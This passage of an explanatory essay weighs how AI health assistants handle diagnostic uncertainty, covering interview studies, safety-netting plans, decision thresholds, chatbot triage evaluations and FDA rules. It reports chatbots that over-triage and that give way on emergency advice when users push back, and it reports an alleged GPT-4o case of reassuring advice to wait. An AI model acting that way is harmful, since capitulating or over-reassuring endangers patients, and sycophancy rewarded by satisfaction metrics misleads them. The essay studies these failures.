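The reported diagnoses are another weakness. Only 1,228 participants, about 9% of those who completed a conversation, gave a usable one, and some may have misremembered it or been misdiagnosed. The researchers also could not control how early in an illness people described their symptoms, so the results do not show how well questions work at hour eight.

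The model is also old now. Newer Gemini models produced only slightly better diagnoses when the researchers gave them the same transcripts, but that test could not show whether they would have asked better questions.

### From too few questions to too many

Two years earlier, letting models ask questions often made them less accurate. In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) gave models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 a patient's age, sex and main complaint, followed by a multiple-choice question. When the models were told they could ask for more information before answering, their accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% in relative terms, although GPT-4 improved. The models usually asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for things that weren't in the record, and removing either kind of exchange raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 2 points.

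The same researchers then added a separate step in which the model rated its confidence and explained the rating before deciding whether to ask a question. Their best version was 22.3% more accurate than the basic one, but it closed only about half of the gap in accuracy between answering from the first few facts and answering from the full record.

The newer results are better partly because the models are better and partly because the designs are different. SymptomAI's instructions made it interview the patient, and MedClarify keeps asking questions until it meets a stopping condition. Neither design leaves the model to decide whether to ask a first question, but knowing when to stop asking is still difficult.

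Models that decide for themselves when to stop asking questions can stop too early. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases (*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, 2026). Each case had three rounds, and the models had to request test results and other facts one at a time. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results needed for choosing a treatment became available. Models that obtained more information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't prove that more requests would have helped, since better models may both request more and reason better.

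In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found the opposite failure. They created simulated patients who could have several illnesses at once. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could ask up to 20 questions from a menu of 49 and stop whenever it was ready to give a diagnosis. It asked all 20 in 334 of 336 consultations and 19 in the other two.

For comparison, the researchers trained a decision tree, a simple program in which each answer determines the next question.

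| | GPT-5.6 | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average questions, one illness | 20 | 10 |
| Average questions, two illnesses | 20 | 7.5 |
| Exactly right, one illness | 36% | 93% |
| Exactly right, two illnesses | 17% | 82% |

The comparison puts GPT-5.6 at a disadvantage. The tree had learned from 10,752 simulated records of the same kind, while GPT-5.6 ran with its reasoning setting off and was told not to stop after finding one likely diagnosis. Its questions weren't the only problem, because even when given the answers to the tree's questions, it named exactly the right illnesses in only 47% of the one-illness cases and 23% of the others.

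In free conversation, the same model did stop asking questions on its own. When Kesmen and colleagues made it continue for up to 20 questions, the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. Asking more questions is therefore not a safe default, even when the patient is willing to keep answering.

The instructions may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Kesmen and colleagues' prompt urged the model to keep investigating, while Braitsch and colleagues' test ended a case after too many wrong requests. Neither study's models seemed to consider what the next answer would change. Before each question, an assistant could work out what it would advise after each likely answer, and stop asking if the advice is the same for all of them. It should also check whether two answers together could change the advice when neither would alone.

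### Delay, fatigue and silence

Some complaints are too urgent for questions to come first. One of Wong and colleagues' examples is a 50-year-old man who has had severe chest pain for an hour. MedClarify asked him ten questions and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas. Without its selection method, the system also asked ten questions but wrongly diagnosed a heart problem. This is a success for MedClarify as a test of diagnosis, but if such a man were at home, an assistant should tell him he needs emergency help before asking him anything.

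A value-of-information analysis leads to the same conclusion if it includes the harm from delay. Suppose the man in the running example had already described symptoms that put his probability of appendicitis at 0.30. Asking whether his pain had moved could lower this only to 0.16, still above the threshold for sending him in. The assistant should therefore send him in and leave the remaining questions to the doctor. The objection is strong against a fixed interview that every user must finish, but much weaker against a question that could change the advice.

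Long interviews also tire people. Of about 40,000 people who enrolled in the SymptomAI study, only 13,917 completed a conversation, though many could have dropped out for other reasons. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts the burden on the user directly against each question, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trains assistants to work within the effort users choose to make. Either approach would favour one or two good questions over twenty.

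Some people don't answer the questions they are asked. In a SymptomAI conversation that clinicians rated as poor, the user wrote only "Fatigue". The agent replied with a bulleted list of questions about how long it had lasted, how bad it was and what other symptoms there were. The user wrote "Headache". The agent sent another list about the headache, and the user went back to the fatigue and said it had lasted about a year. The agent then gave a general list of causes that included thyroid disorders, and the user later reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition. In a conversation rated as good, the agent asked one or two questions at a time, the user answered nearly all of them, and the first diagnosis on the agent's list was correct.

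If only 60% of people reply, asking whether the pain has moved is worth 60% as much, or about 0.02 units, which still outweighs the few seconds of typing. The larger loss is to the other 40%, who leave without any advice if the assistant withholds it until they reply.

### A partial answer followed by one question

The main compromise is to say what is already clear and then ask the one question most likely to change the advice. SymptomAI's live-list agent came close to this, giving a provisional list at every turn and asking no more than two questions. Both this agent and the version that withheld its list until the end did significantly better than the user-led agent. Showing a list early therefore did not cancel the benefit of the interview, though the study was not designed to detect a small difference between the two versions.

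An early list of possible diagnoses could still do harm by fixing attention on the first idea. When Kesmen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 patients with two equally severe illnesses, it identified the illness that caused the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other. A model that has already named a likely diagnosis may be even less likely to revise it, and so may the patient. Calling the list provisional might help a little, but asking a question that could prove it wrong would probably help more.

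The reply sketched earlier for the man with stomach pain would fit this pattern if it only asked whether the pain has moved. But it also tells him to get examined today if the pain settles in the lower right, so he knows what to do even if he never writes back. The instruction also covers the case where the pain hasn't moved by hour eight but has by hour twelve.

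## The case for waiting with a plan for return

Telling the man to get examined if his pain moves turns the next few hours into a test. General practitioners (GPs) routinely use watchful waiting in this way and call it the test of time. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) reports that most primary care consultations end without a definite diagnosis, and that GPs have to find the serious illnesses without overwhelming specialists or putting everyone else through needless tests. According to the paper, the test of time is useful but can harm patients unless the doctor combines it with safety-netting. This section therefore argues for waiting only with a plan for return.

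### What twelve hours can reveal

Suppose that within twelve hours 90% of appendicitis cases get worse, and so do 10% of all other cases. These figures are invented, like the rest of the running case. Among 10,000 men with his symptoms, they give:

| After twelve hours | Men with appendicitis | Men without it | Probability of appendicitis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worse | 360 | 960 | 0.27 |
| Not worse | 40 | 8,640 | 0.005 |

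Getting worse is nine times as common with appendicitis as without it, so it is much stronger evidence than pain that has moved, for which even the higher likelihood ratio was only 3.2. The probability of appendicitis is well above the action threshold of 0.10 if a man gets worse and far below it if he doesn't.

If every man who gets worse goes in for care, waiting misses only the 40 men whose appendicitis has not worsened, or 0.4% of the total. If only 70% go in, it also misses 108 men who got worse and stayed at home, which brings the number missed to 148, or about 1.5%. Most of the missed cases are then men who didn't return, so improving the return rate would help more than finding a better warning sign.

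On the scale used earlier, where a needless examination counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed appendicitis as 9, waiting leads to 0.13 units per man if everyone who gets worse returns. If 70% of them return, whether or not they have appendicitis, it leads to 0.20. Asking once whether the pain had moved led to 0.32, and staying at home regardless led to 0.36.

This comparison makes waiting look better than it is because it leaves out the harm from delay, which could let an appendix perforate. If everyone returns as planned, waiting still does better than the single question unless the delay removes more than about 5 of the 9 units of benefit for each man with appendicitis who goes to hospital. The Swedish guidelines report that surgery up to 24 hours after arrival does not increase perforations, which suggests a smaller loss, but those patients were already in hospital.

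The comparison also assumes that without a plan nobody would go in, however bad the pain became. If half of the men who get worse would go in anyway, a plan that raises this to 70% finds 72 more cases of appendicitis in 10,000, instead of 252.

Some causes leave no time for the test. A twisted testicle can be lost within hours, and this man's pain has already lasted eight hours, so an assistant has to ask about pain in the testicles before it suggests waiting.

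### How doctors manage not knowing

There is little research on what GPs do when they are unsure of a diagnosis. Alam, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues (2017), in *Managing diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, searched sixteen databases and found only ten studies, mostly of low to moderate quality.

The most practical of the ten is an American study from 1996, which recorded nine physicians as they saw people trained to act as patients. It identified nine strategies. In some, the doctor explains the symptoms, describes their likely course and negotiates the plan with the patient. Others, such as keeping diagnostic options open, setting a time limit on the safety net and planning for what might go wrong, guard against error.

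Doctors don't always behave this way. In another of the studies, actors posing as patients visited doctors unannounced and described ambiguous symptoms. The doctors were more likely to ignore the ambiguity and become more directive than to acknowledge it and explore the patient's concerns. A German survey linked doctors' intolerance of uncertainty to more diagnostic activity. It also found that GPs rely on waiting to see how symptoms develop, together with what they know about the patient's family and job, which an assistant reading a stranger's two-line message doesn't know.

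*How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care*, the study of recorded British consultations, found that about half of these plans asked the patient to watch for symptoms that persisted or got worse. GPs mostly gave this kind of advice when they had neither prescribed anything nor ordered further tests.

### What a usable plan contains

Roger Neighbour, a British GP, introduced the term safety-netting in 1987. As Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe it, a GP making a preliminary diagnosis should ask what will happen if the diagnosis is right, how they will know if it is wrong, and what they would do then. The patient has to be able to answer these questions too, because they will be the one watching the symptoms. So the plan needs an expected course, warning signs, a time limit and a place to go.

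| Part of the plan | What the assistant could tell the man |
| --- | --- |
| Expected course | This will most likely ease by tomorrow. |
| Warning signs | The pain moves to the lower right, keeps getting worse or hurts when you cough; you vomit repeatedly; a testicle hurts. |
| Time limit | If it hasn't eased by tomorrow morning, see a doctor even if it is no worse. |
| Where to go | For any warning sign, go to an emergency department straight away, including at night. |

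The time limit is there for the 40 men in 10,000 whose appendicitis doesn't get worse in the first twelve hours. Without it, they could wait for a warning sign that comes late or not at all.

Naming the place to seek care matters because people also ask about symptoms when most surgeries are closed. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot in which questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening and at night.

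GPs often leave out parts of the plan for return. In *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care*, 56% of the plans had no timescale and 14% had no instructions for what to do if the symptom appeared or persisted. Nearly half used weak wording such as "you could come back". In 91% of cases it was up to the patient to arrange any further visit. The GPs asked patients only to confirm the plan, then almost immediately turned to the computer or began to usher them out. No patient openly disagreed. The patients were all over 50 and the study had only ten GPs, so the percentages are rough.

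Friedemann Smith and colleagues add that the doctor should explain why waiting is reasonable and which diseases they considered, because patients who don't hear this can feel dismissed and may hesitate to return. Showing people a sign works better than describing it. Their example is the tumbler test for meningococcal disease, which involves pressing a glass against a rash to see whether it fades. Patients also need written information they can reread.

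An assistant has an advantage on that last point, because the man can still read the conversation on his phone at three in the morning. It also has no other patients waiting, so it has little excuse for leaving out the timescale.

It is unclear how much any of this raises the return rate. Friedemann Smith and colleagues' review included 64 research articles, of which 36 were qualitative and only two were randomised trials.

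### A trial of waiting against testing

van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions*, tested waiting in Dutch general practice. They randomly assigned practices to three groups. One had instructions to order blood tests immediately, another to wait four weeks, and the third to wait four weeks with the help of training sessions and a practice visit. The 498 patients had fatigue, abdominal complaints, muscle or joint complaints, weight changes or itching that the GP could not explain.

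| | Immediate tests | Waiting | Waiting with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 229 | 95 | 174 |
| Had tests ordered at the first visit | 92% | 14% | 16% |
| GP asked them to return if the complaint persisted | 67% | 89% | 83% |

The GPs largely followed their instructions, and the training made no detectable difference. About four weeks later, 52 patients came back, and GPs ordered tests for six of those in the waiting groups. Waiting therefore replaced most of the tests rather than postponing them.

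Ordering fewer tests benefits patients when disease is unlikely. Van Bokhoven and colleagues roughly estimate that under 5% of such patients have a physical disease. The GPs who ordered tests ordered six or seven at a time. If each of seven tests wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, independently of the others, about 30% of healthy patients will get at least one abnormal result to worry about.

The trial shows that GPs can wait, but not that waiting is safe, because it counted tests and not missed diseases. Most of the patients who stayed away had probably recovered, but some may have been too reassured to return or may have given up. The trial also provides little evidence about a man who may have appendicitis, because GPs left out anyone whose complaint alarmed them and because a four-week wait is very different from a twelve-hour one.

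Van Bokhoven and colleagues compare their approach with delayed prescribing, in which the doctor writes an antibiotic prescription at the first visit and tells the patient to start it only if the illness lasts beyond a set time or becomes severe enough. The patient doesn't need a second appointment, which removes one reason for plans to fail. The drawback is that nobody reassesses the patient before treatment starts. An appendix operation can't be handed over in advance like a prescription, but an assistant can still make the next step easier. It could, for example, find the nearest emergency department while the patient still feels well enough to take in the information.

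### How waiting goes wrong

Some of the failures appear in malpractice claims. In *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions* (2025), Jacobse, Rijkels-Otters and colleagues screened 1,477 closed claims about diagnosis against Dutch GPs. They kept 261 in which the diagnosis was uncertain and the GP had more than one defensible option, which could include waiting. In 233 of these, the patient reported a missed or delayed diagnosis, most often of a fracture. Complaints that the GP had not ordered a test outnumbered complaints about unnecessary or incorrect tests by 137 to 18.

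The researchers then read 90 of the files in full and found that one theme was the use of time as a diagnostic tool. GPs defended waiting by saying there had been no alarm signs. They considered it sound as long as someone had arranged follow-up and told the patient what to watch for. Patients replied that this had not always happened. One said they had lived with a fracture for a very long time because the GP had never told them to come back if the symptoms persisted. In another file, a GP wrote that appendicitis had not been one of the likelier diagnoses given the patient's symptoms.

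Across the files, doctors and patients often gave conflicting accounts of the consultation. Some GPs said they had given safety-netting advice. A patient may well not take a spoken "come back if it doesn't settle" as an instruction, so both could be telling the truth. A written plan would at least show what the doctor had advised.

Claims can't show how often waiting fails. They cover a small fraction of serious errors, usually those with extreme outcomes, and people seldom sue over a test they didn't need. The 137 to 18 split therefore reflects what makes patients complain more than which mistake is more common.

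### When an assistant gives the advice

A GP who tells someone to wait has usually examined them first. In the Dutch trial, a complaint counted as unexplained only after the GP had taken a history and done a physical examination. An assistant advises waiting without an examination, so the same advice carries more risk. Suppose a normal examination would have cut the man's probability of appendicitis from 0.04 to 0.01. If 70% returned, waiting would then mean missing appendicitis in about 0.4% of such men instead of 1.5%.

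An assistant may also have no way to follow up. GP practices have software for this. *Harnessing the Electronic Health Care Record to Optimize Patient Safety* (Black, Bhuiya and colleagues, 2022) describes tools that can text a reminder to a patient or alert the doctor when someone has not come back in time. None of the tools met all nine of the paper's criteria, and there is little evidence that such software works. One evaluation of a cancer tool found higher detection rates, but an independent one found only limited evidence of improvement.

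Still, if a message at hour twenty asking the man how he feels raised the return rate from 70% to 90%, it would find 72 more cases of appendicitis in 10,000. An assistant that can't send such a message should tell him so, and suggest that he set an alarm or ask someone to check on him.

The remaining risk is that the assistant tells someone to wait when they should seek care at once. Researchers call advice under-triage when it is less urgent than the case requires, and over-triage when it is more urgent.

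### How well chatbots judge urgency

In a 2026 test published in *Nature Medicine*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home, Hua and colleagues report.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it appears. It rests on four case descriptions, each in 16 variants, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Two describe an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of the 33 answers counted as under-triage, meaning they advised less urgent care than the case required, 28 were about asthma. The physician who checked the replication did not agree that the asthma cases needed emergency department care at once.

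Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the standard version of the four cases to six other models in several formats. In the original format, the model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions.

| Format | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
| --- | --- |
| Original format | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in prose | 35% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer as one letter | 21% |

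When the models answered the patient's wording in prose, every under-triaged answer was scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Those answers had usually advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a ketone reading was high. Across all 60 of the original study's standard cases, 60% of the prose answers told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something the patient would check or report. The scoring gave no credit for this advice, which is called safety-netting. The models may also have given different advice in different formats, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the scoring.

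On the full set, the prose answers received 137 judgements of under-triage and 170 of over-triage. The models leaned towards too much urgency when a case included measurements, but the two errors were about equally common when it included only symptoms, as an early complaint usually does.

Chatbots lean much further towards urgency in psychiatry. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, always by recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In 97.1% of all their errors, they recommended assessment sooner than needed. They did worst on people who needed an assessment within a week, judging the urgency correctly only 19.6% of the time and usually erring by allowing too little waiting. But each message contained every fact needed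 to judge the case and typically ran to more than 500 words, so the result may not apply to someone who types two lines.

Smaller comparisons also look reassuring about emergencies. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital, including a pulmonary embolism. The symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health advice service, missed one, an acute form of glaucoma. Both chatbots recommended overly urgent care for a kidney infection. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%, though the studies define under-triage differently. None of the studies attributed a serious adverse event to the tools. In one, 60% of the users who got overly urgent advice intended to follow it, so over-triage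 can send people to doctors they don't need.

### Plans that are hard to follow, and advice that gives way

Conditional advice can become unusable. Hua and colleagues show ChatGPT-5.5's reply to a user who wrote only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply began with self-care, then listed about a dozen emergency signs and several common causes, and ended with questions. The researchers thought the model should have asked those questions next, with a brief safety precaution, and that a dizzy person would struggle to find them in the reply. They tested 11 models on cases that reveal facts in stages. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models asked a question only 33.5% of the time when that was the right response.

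Fraile Navarro and colleagues are more favourable to conditional answers, which they see as a reasonable first turn in a conversation. Each view seems right for some replies. A reply with five warning signs and one time limit gives the reader a plan, but a dozen signs followed by a page of causes leave the reader to work out the plan alone.

Single replies also can't show whether an assistant sticks to its advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested chatbots for three health services, in South Africa, Kenya and India, with simulated users who had realistic constraints and replied over several turns. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then backed down. The developers fixed the problem before releasing the revised safety measures or expanding the services. A safety net depends on the assistant holding firm, because a man whose pain has moved at midnight may well reply that he would rather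 wait until morning. *SIM-UT* also notes that measures such as user satisfaction would reward the chatbot for agreeing with the user.

### The pulmonary embolism lawsuit

The Florida lawsuit mentioned at the start concerns advice to wait. Scott Winters, a former pastor who had discussed his health for months with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he alleges that the chatbot told him his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure were not yet serious, and that he should rest in a recliner and limit his movement until he had at least 8 to 10 more episodes. A couple of weeks later, he asked about tenderness in his groin, which the chatbot allegedly called "not something dangerous". Hours after that, on 13 July 2025, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, which his doctors reportedly thought his immobility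 had probably caused.

These are one side's claims, and the complaint quotes a selection from several hundred messages. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

If the account is accurate, Winters had a plan for return, but it was a bad one. He was to see a doctor after a certain number of further episodes, with no date by which he should go regardless. Waiting also carried its own danger, since long immobility raises the risk of blood clots. And when a new symptom appeared, the chatbot allegedly attributed it to his long-standing gut and pelvic problems, when it should have asked whether the original explanation was wrong.

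The complaint also alleges that the chatbot reminded Winters to consult a doctor less often as the conversations went on. In October 2024, when he asked about numbness in his thigh, it had told him when to seek medical attention. A test that gives a chatbot one clear description of a pulmonary embolism would not reveal such a change over months of use.

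## The case for committing to one answer or action

The case for an assistant committing to an action is much stronger than the case for committing to a diagnosis. If it tells the man with stomach pain that he has a gut infection, it is guessing, because nobody could know the cause at hour eight. Telling him to go to hospital doesn't require knowing the cause. Going only has to be better than his other options, given what he has said, and the advice can still have been good if the doctor finds nothing.

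One action can also cover several diagnoses. A woman with sudden chest pain might have a 5% chance each of a heart attack, a clot in the lung and a torn aorta. Each is below the man's 10% threshold for action, but together they give her a 15% chance of needing a hospital urgently. An assistant that waits for one diagnosis to stand out will keep her at home. If nothing she could add would change the advice, the known facts are enough to determine what she should do, even though the cause is still uncertain. For the man, adding appendicitis to the other urgent causes gives only 6%, which is still below the threshold.

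### Treatment before diagnosis

Doctors routinely act this way against infections that can kill within hours, such as bacterial meningitis, an infection of the lining around the brain and spinal cord. Confirming it requires blood tests and a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the lower spine. But under *Meningitis (bacterial) and meningococcal disease* (2024), a guideline from NICE, which advises the health service in England, suspicion alone is enough for an emergency transfer to hospital, and antibiotics should start within an hour of arrival. The tests come first only if they are safe and won't significantly delay the antibiotics.

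Doctors can also suspect the illness without seeing all the typical symptoms. Fever, headache, a stiff neck and confusion or drowsiness together call for strong suspicion, but NICE warns that the illness can start with non-specific symptoms and that young adults who have it may look well. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that delayed treatment can be fatal. The committee based its transfer advice on its members' knowledge and experience.

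Similar rules apply to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of specialists, revised them in 2026. The reviews *Sepsis* and *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* describe when to give antibiotics in hospital. *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* (Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond, 2026) lists a new recommendation for ambulances.

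| Situation | What doctors or ambulance crews should do |
| --- | --- |
| Suspected bacterial meningitis | Transfer as an emergency; antibiotics within 1 hour of arrival |
| Strongly suspected bacterial meningitis, with a significant delay in transfer | Antibiotics before hospital |
| Septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure), even if only possible | Antibiotics within 1 hour |
| Probable sepsis without shock | Antibiotics within 1 hour |
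| Possible sepsis without shock | Investigate quickly; antibiotics within 3 hours if concern remains |
| Probable sepsis with low blood pressure, over 60 minutes from assessment in hospital | Antibiotics in the ambulance |

These rules also limit early treatment. When a patient has possible sepsis without shock, doctors have up to three hours to look for another explanation. When they suspect meningitis, they must not delay the transfer to hospital to give antibiotics, and NICE rules out giving them before hospital to anyone with a severe allergy to the two recommended drugs. But when they strongly suspect meningococcal disease, which can infect the blood as well as the lining of the brain, they should give antibiotics as soon as possible before hospital, unless that would delay the journey.

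The evidence for the exact timings is weak. UMEM's *Educational Pearls*, a teaching series for emergency doctors, lists both the one-hour and the three-hour sepsis recommendations as based on very low-certainty evidence. Azevedo and colleagues say the same of the guideline more generally, and report critics' concern that fixed protocols could discourage doctors from judging each patient individually. The argument for acting early therefore depends mostly on how much worse it is to miss a case than to treat someone needlessly. If it is 100 times as bad, the action threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, and a doctor should act even when the disease is very unlikely.

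### The two-threshold model

The action threshold used so far compares acting with not acting. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first. In their model, a doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the "testing threshold", treats without testing if it is above a higher "test-treatment threshold", and tests if it is in between.

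The thresholds follow from comparing the three options. As before, p is the probability of disease, B the benefit of a needed action and C the harm of a needless one. Let S be the test's sensitivity, F its false-positive rate (1 minus its specificity) and k the cost of doing the test. Compared with doing nothing, the average gains are:

acting at once: pB − (1 − p)C

testing, then acting only on a positive result: pSB − (1 − p)FC − k

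Testing is exactly as good as doing nothing when the second line equals zero, and exactly as good as acting at once when the two lines are equal. Solving for p in each case gives:

testing threshold = (FC + k) / (FC + SB)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − F)C − k) / ((1 − F)C + (1 − S)B)

*Testing and Test Treatment Thresholds*, a Medical Algorithms reference page for clinicians, covers the simpler case of a test with no risk to the patient (k = 0).

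For the man, the test is asking whether his pain has moved, with the illustrative sensitivity of 0.64 and specificity of 0.80 used earlier. Suppose the burden of asking is 0.02 units, or about six minutes of his time on the earlier scale. With B = 9 and C = 1, the thresholds are 0.22 / 5.96 ≈ 0.037 and 0.78 / 4.04 ≈ 0.193.

| Probability of appendicitis | Best advice |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.037 | Wait, without asking |
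| 0.037 to 0.193 | Ask whether the pain has moved, and go for an examination if it has |
| Above 0.193 | Go at once |

At 0.04, the man is just inside the range where asking the question is better than telling him to wait. Asking improves his prospects by only 0.018 units after subtracting the burden of the question, so telling him to wait without asking would be almost as good.

The advice again depends on numbers that nobody knows well. With the lower likelihood ratio of 2.06 for moved pain and the same sensitivity, the testing threshold rises to 0.054, and he falls below it.

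The model helps to explain the sepsis rules. A slow test has a high k if the patient gets worse during the wait, and a high k lowers the probability at which it is best to treat at once. Every hour of investigation may do great harm to a patient in shock, so doctors treat even a possible case immediately. Waiting is less risky for a stable patient, and a result that points to another illness can spare them the antibiotics.

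Watching how symptoms develop is also a test, and usually a better one than asking a question. The comparison here uses the earlier figures for a twelve-hour wait and assumes that everyone who gets worse goes in. If the delay does no harm, sending the man in at once is better than waiting only when his probability of appendicitis is above 0.50. If the delay removes 5 of the 9 units of benefit, that threshold falls to 0.14. At a probability of 0.04, waiting with a plan is better in both cases.

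*The threshold model revisited* makes two criticisms of the original model. First, the model can count the same harm twice when the definition of a disease includes its outcomes. In the man's case, B = 9 is an average over all appendicitis, including cases that would heal without surgery. If p were instead the probability of appendicitis that will perforate without treatment, B would have to be larger, because every case would then be serious. Second, the model doesn't explicitly include the values of the person deciding. An assistant could partly correct for this by asking about them. A man who lives two hours from a hospital, or who would have to pay for a scan himself, may reasonably have a higher threshold than one who lives next door to a free clinic.

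### The harm that caution does

An assistant can be too cautious by sending everyone to a doctor or by refusing to give firm advice until it knows more.

If the assistant sent in every man with these symptoms, it would cause 24 needless examinations for each case of appendicitis. Some of those men would have scans and chance abnormal results that lead to more tests. Other patients would also wait longer, but C covers only harm to the man himself. If including the harm to others doubled C, the action threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. This could matter for a chatbot that gives the same advice to very many people. The triage studies described earlier found that chatbots often recommend more urgent care than a case requires.

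Needless treatment can also harm people other than the patient. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* argues that doctors must balance early treatment against unnecessary exposure to antibiotics, which encourages bacteria that resist several drugs. An assistant that only sends people for assessment does less of this harm, because a doctor still decides the treatment.

Holding back can also do harm, and sepsis again provides evidence. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* followed 29,647 adults who came to hospital with presumed bacterial sepsis. Those who received antibiotics in time were less likely to die within 30 days, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, their long-term conditions and their symptoms on arrival. The study was observational, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the result. Randomised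 trials are difficult because few doctors would agree to delay antibiotics on purpose. The paper also cites earlier work in which patients in shock gained most from early treatment, which fits the stricter rule for them.

None of this applies directly to a man with a 4% chance of appendicitis. Given the Swedish findings on perforations, a few hours probably matter far less to him than to someone in septic shock, and an assistant that treats both cases as equally urgent will misjudge one of them.

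### Does a firm answer stop people thinking?

The main objection to committing is that people stop looking for other explanations once they have an answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to. The FDA adds that the bias grows in urgent situations because people have less time to consider anything else. This complicates the case for committing, since urgent situations are also where firm advice is most useful.

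The objection is strongest against a firm diagnosis. A man who believes he has a gut infection may interpret each new symptom as part of it, and so may the assistant, as allegedly happened in the Florida case. A firm instruction to get examined carries less of this risk, because a clinician will then look for the cause. Telling him to stay at home is more dangerous, because there may be no one else to check that advice.

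The usual reply is that firm advice can include the conditions for changing it. If the assistant tells the man to stay at home and adds the warning signs and time limit from the plan for return, he knows what to do and what would make the advice wrong. NICE recommends something similar for hospital doctors who suspect meningitis. While treatment goes ahead, they should explain to patients and families why they suspect it, how uncertain they are and when they expect to know more.

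This reply is convincing about the wording, but like any plan for when to return for care, it depends on people noticing that a condition has been met and acting on it. Conditional advice also doesn't help in an emergency that is already under way. The woman with chest pain needs one instruction, and the assistant can explain it once she is in the ambulance.

### How the FDA treats a single recommendation

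Regulation can also influence whether software commits to one answer. In the United States, software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. The third is that it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software had to offer several options to meet this criterion. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that developers had to build in an artificial choice even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course.

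The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is a tool that gives clinicians a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The tool may name a single diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable" and the clinician reviews it. The man's case would not qualify, because there is a 15% chance that the most likely explanation is wrong.

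This is a limited concession. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law and does not explain how a developer should judge that only one option is appropriate. The agency could presumably also change its enforcement policy again.

The concession also doesn't cover the cases where firm advice matters most. The FDA would leave alone a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not one that predicts it for the next 24 hours. It treats software that alerts clinicians to possible sepsis as a device. National Law Review notes that the revision removed time-critical decisions as a reason for failing the third criterion, but they are still a reason for failing the fourth, which requires that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation themselves.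 The FDA reasons that they are unlikely to have time in an emergency.

The exemption also covers only software for health professionals. According to the FDA, software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device however many options it offers, though the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some kinds. The regulatory status of general chatbots is less clear. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticises it for not specifying which functions count as devices.

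That paper proposes to judge risk by how strongly software directs the user and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a score for the risk of future heart trouble would be rated as less directive than an instruction to seek emergency care. It adds that the FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

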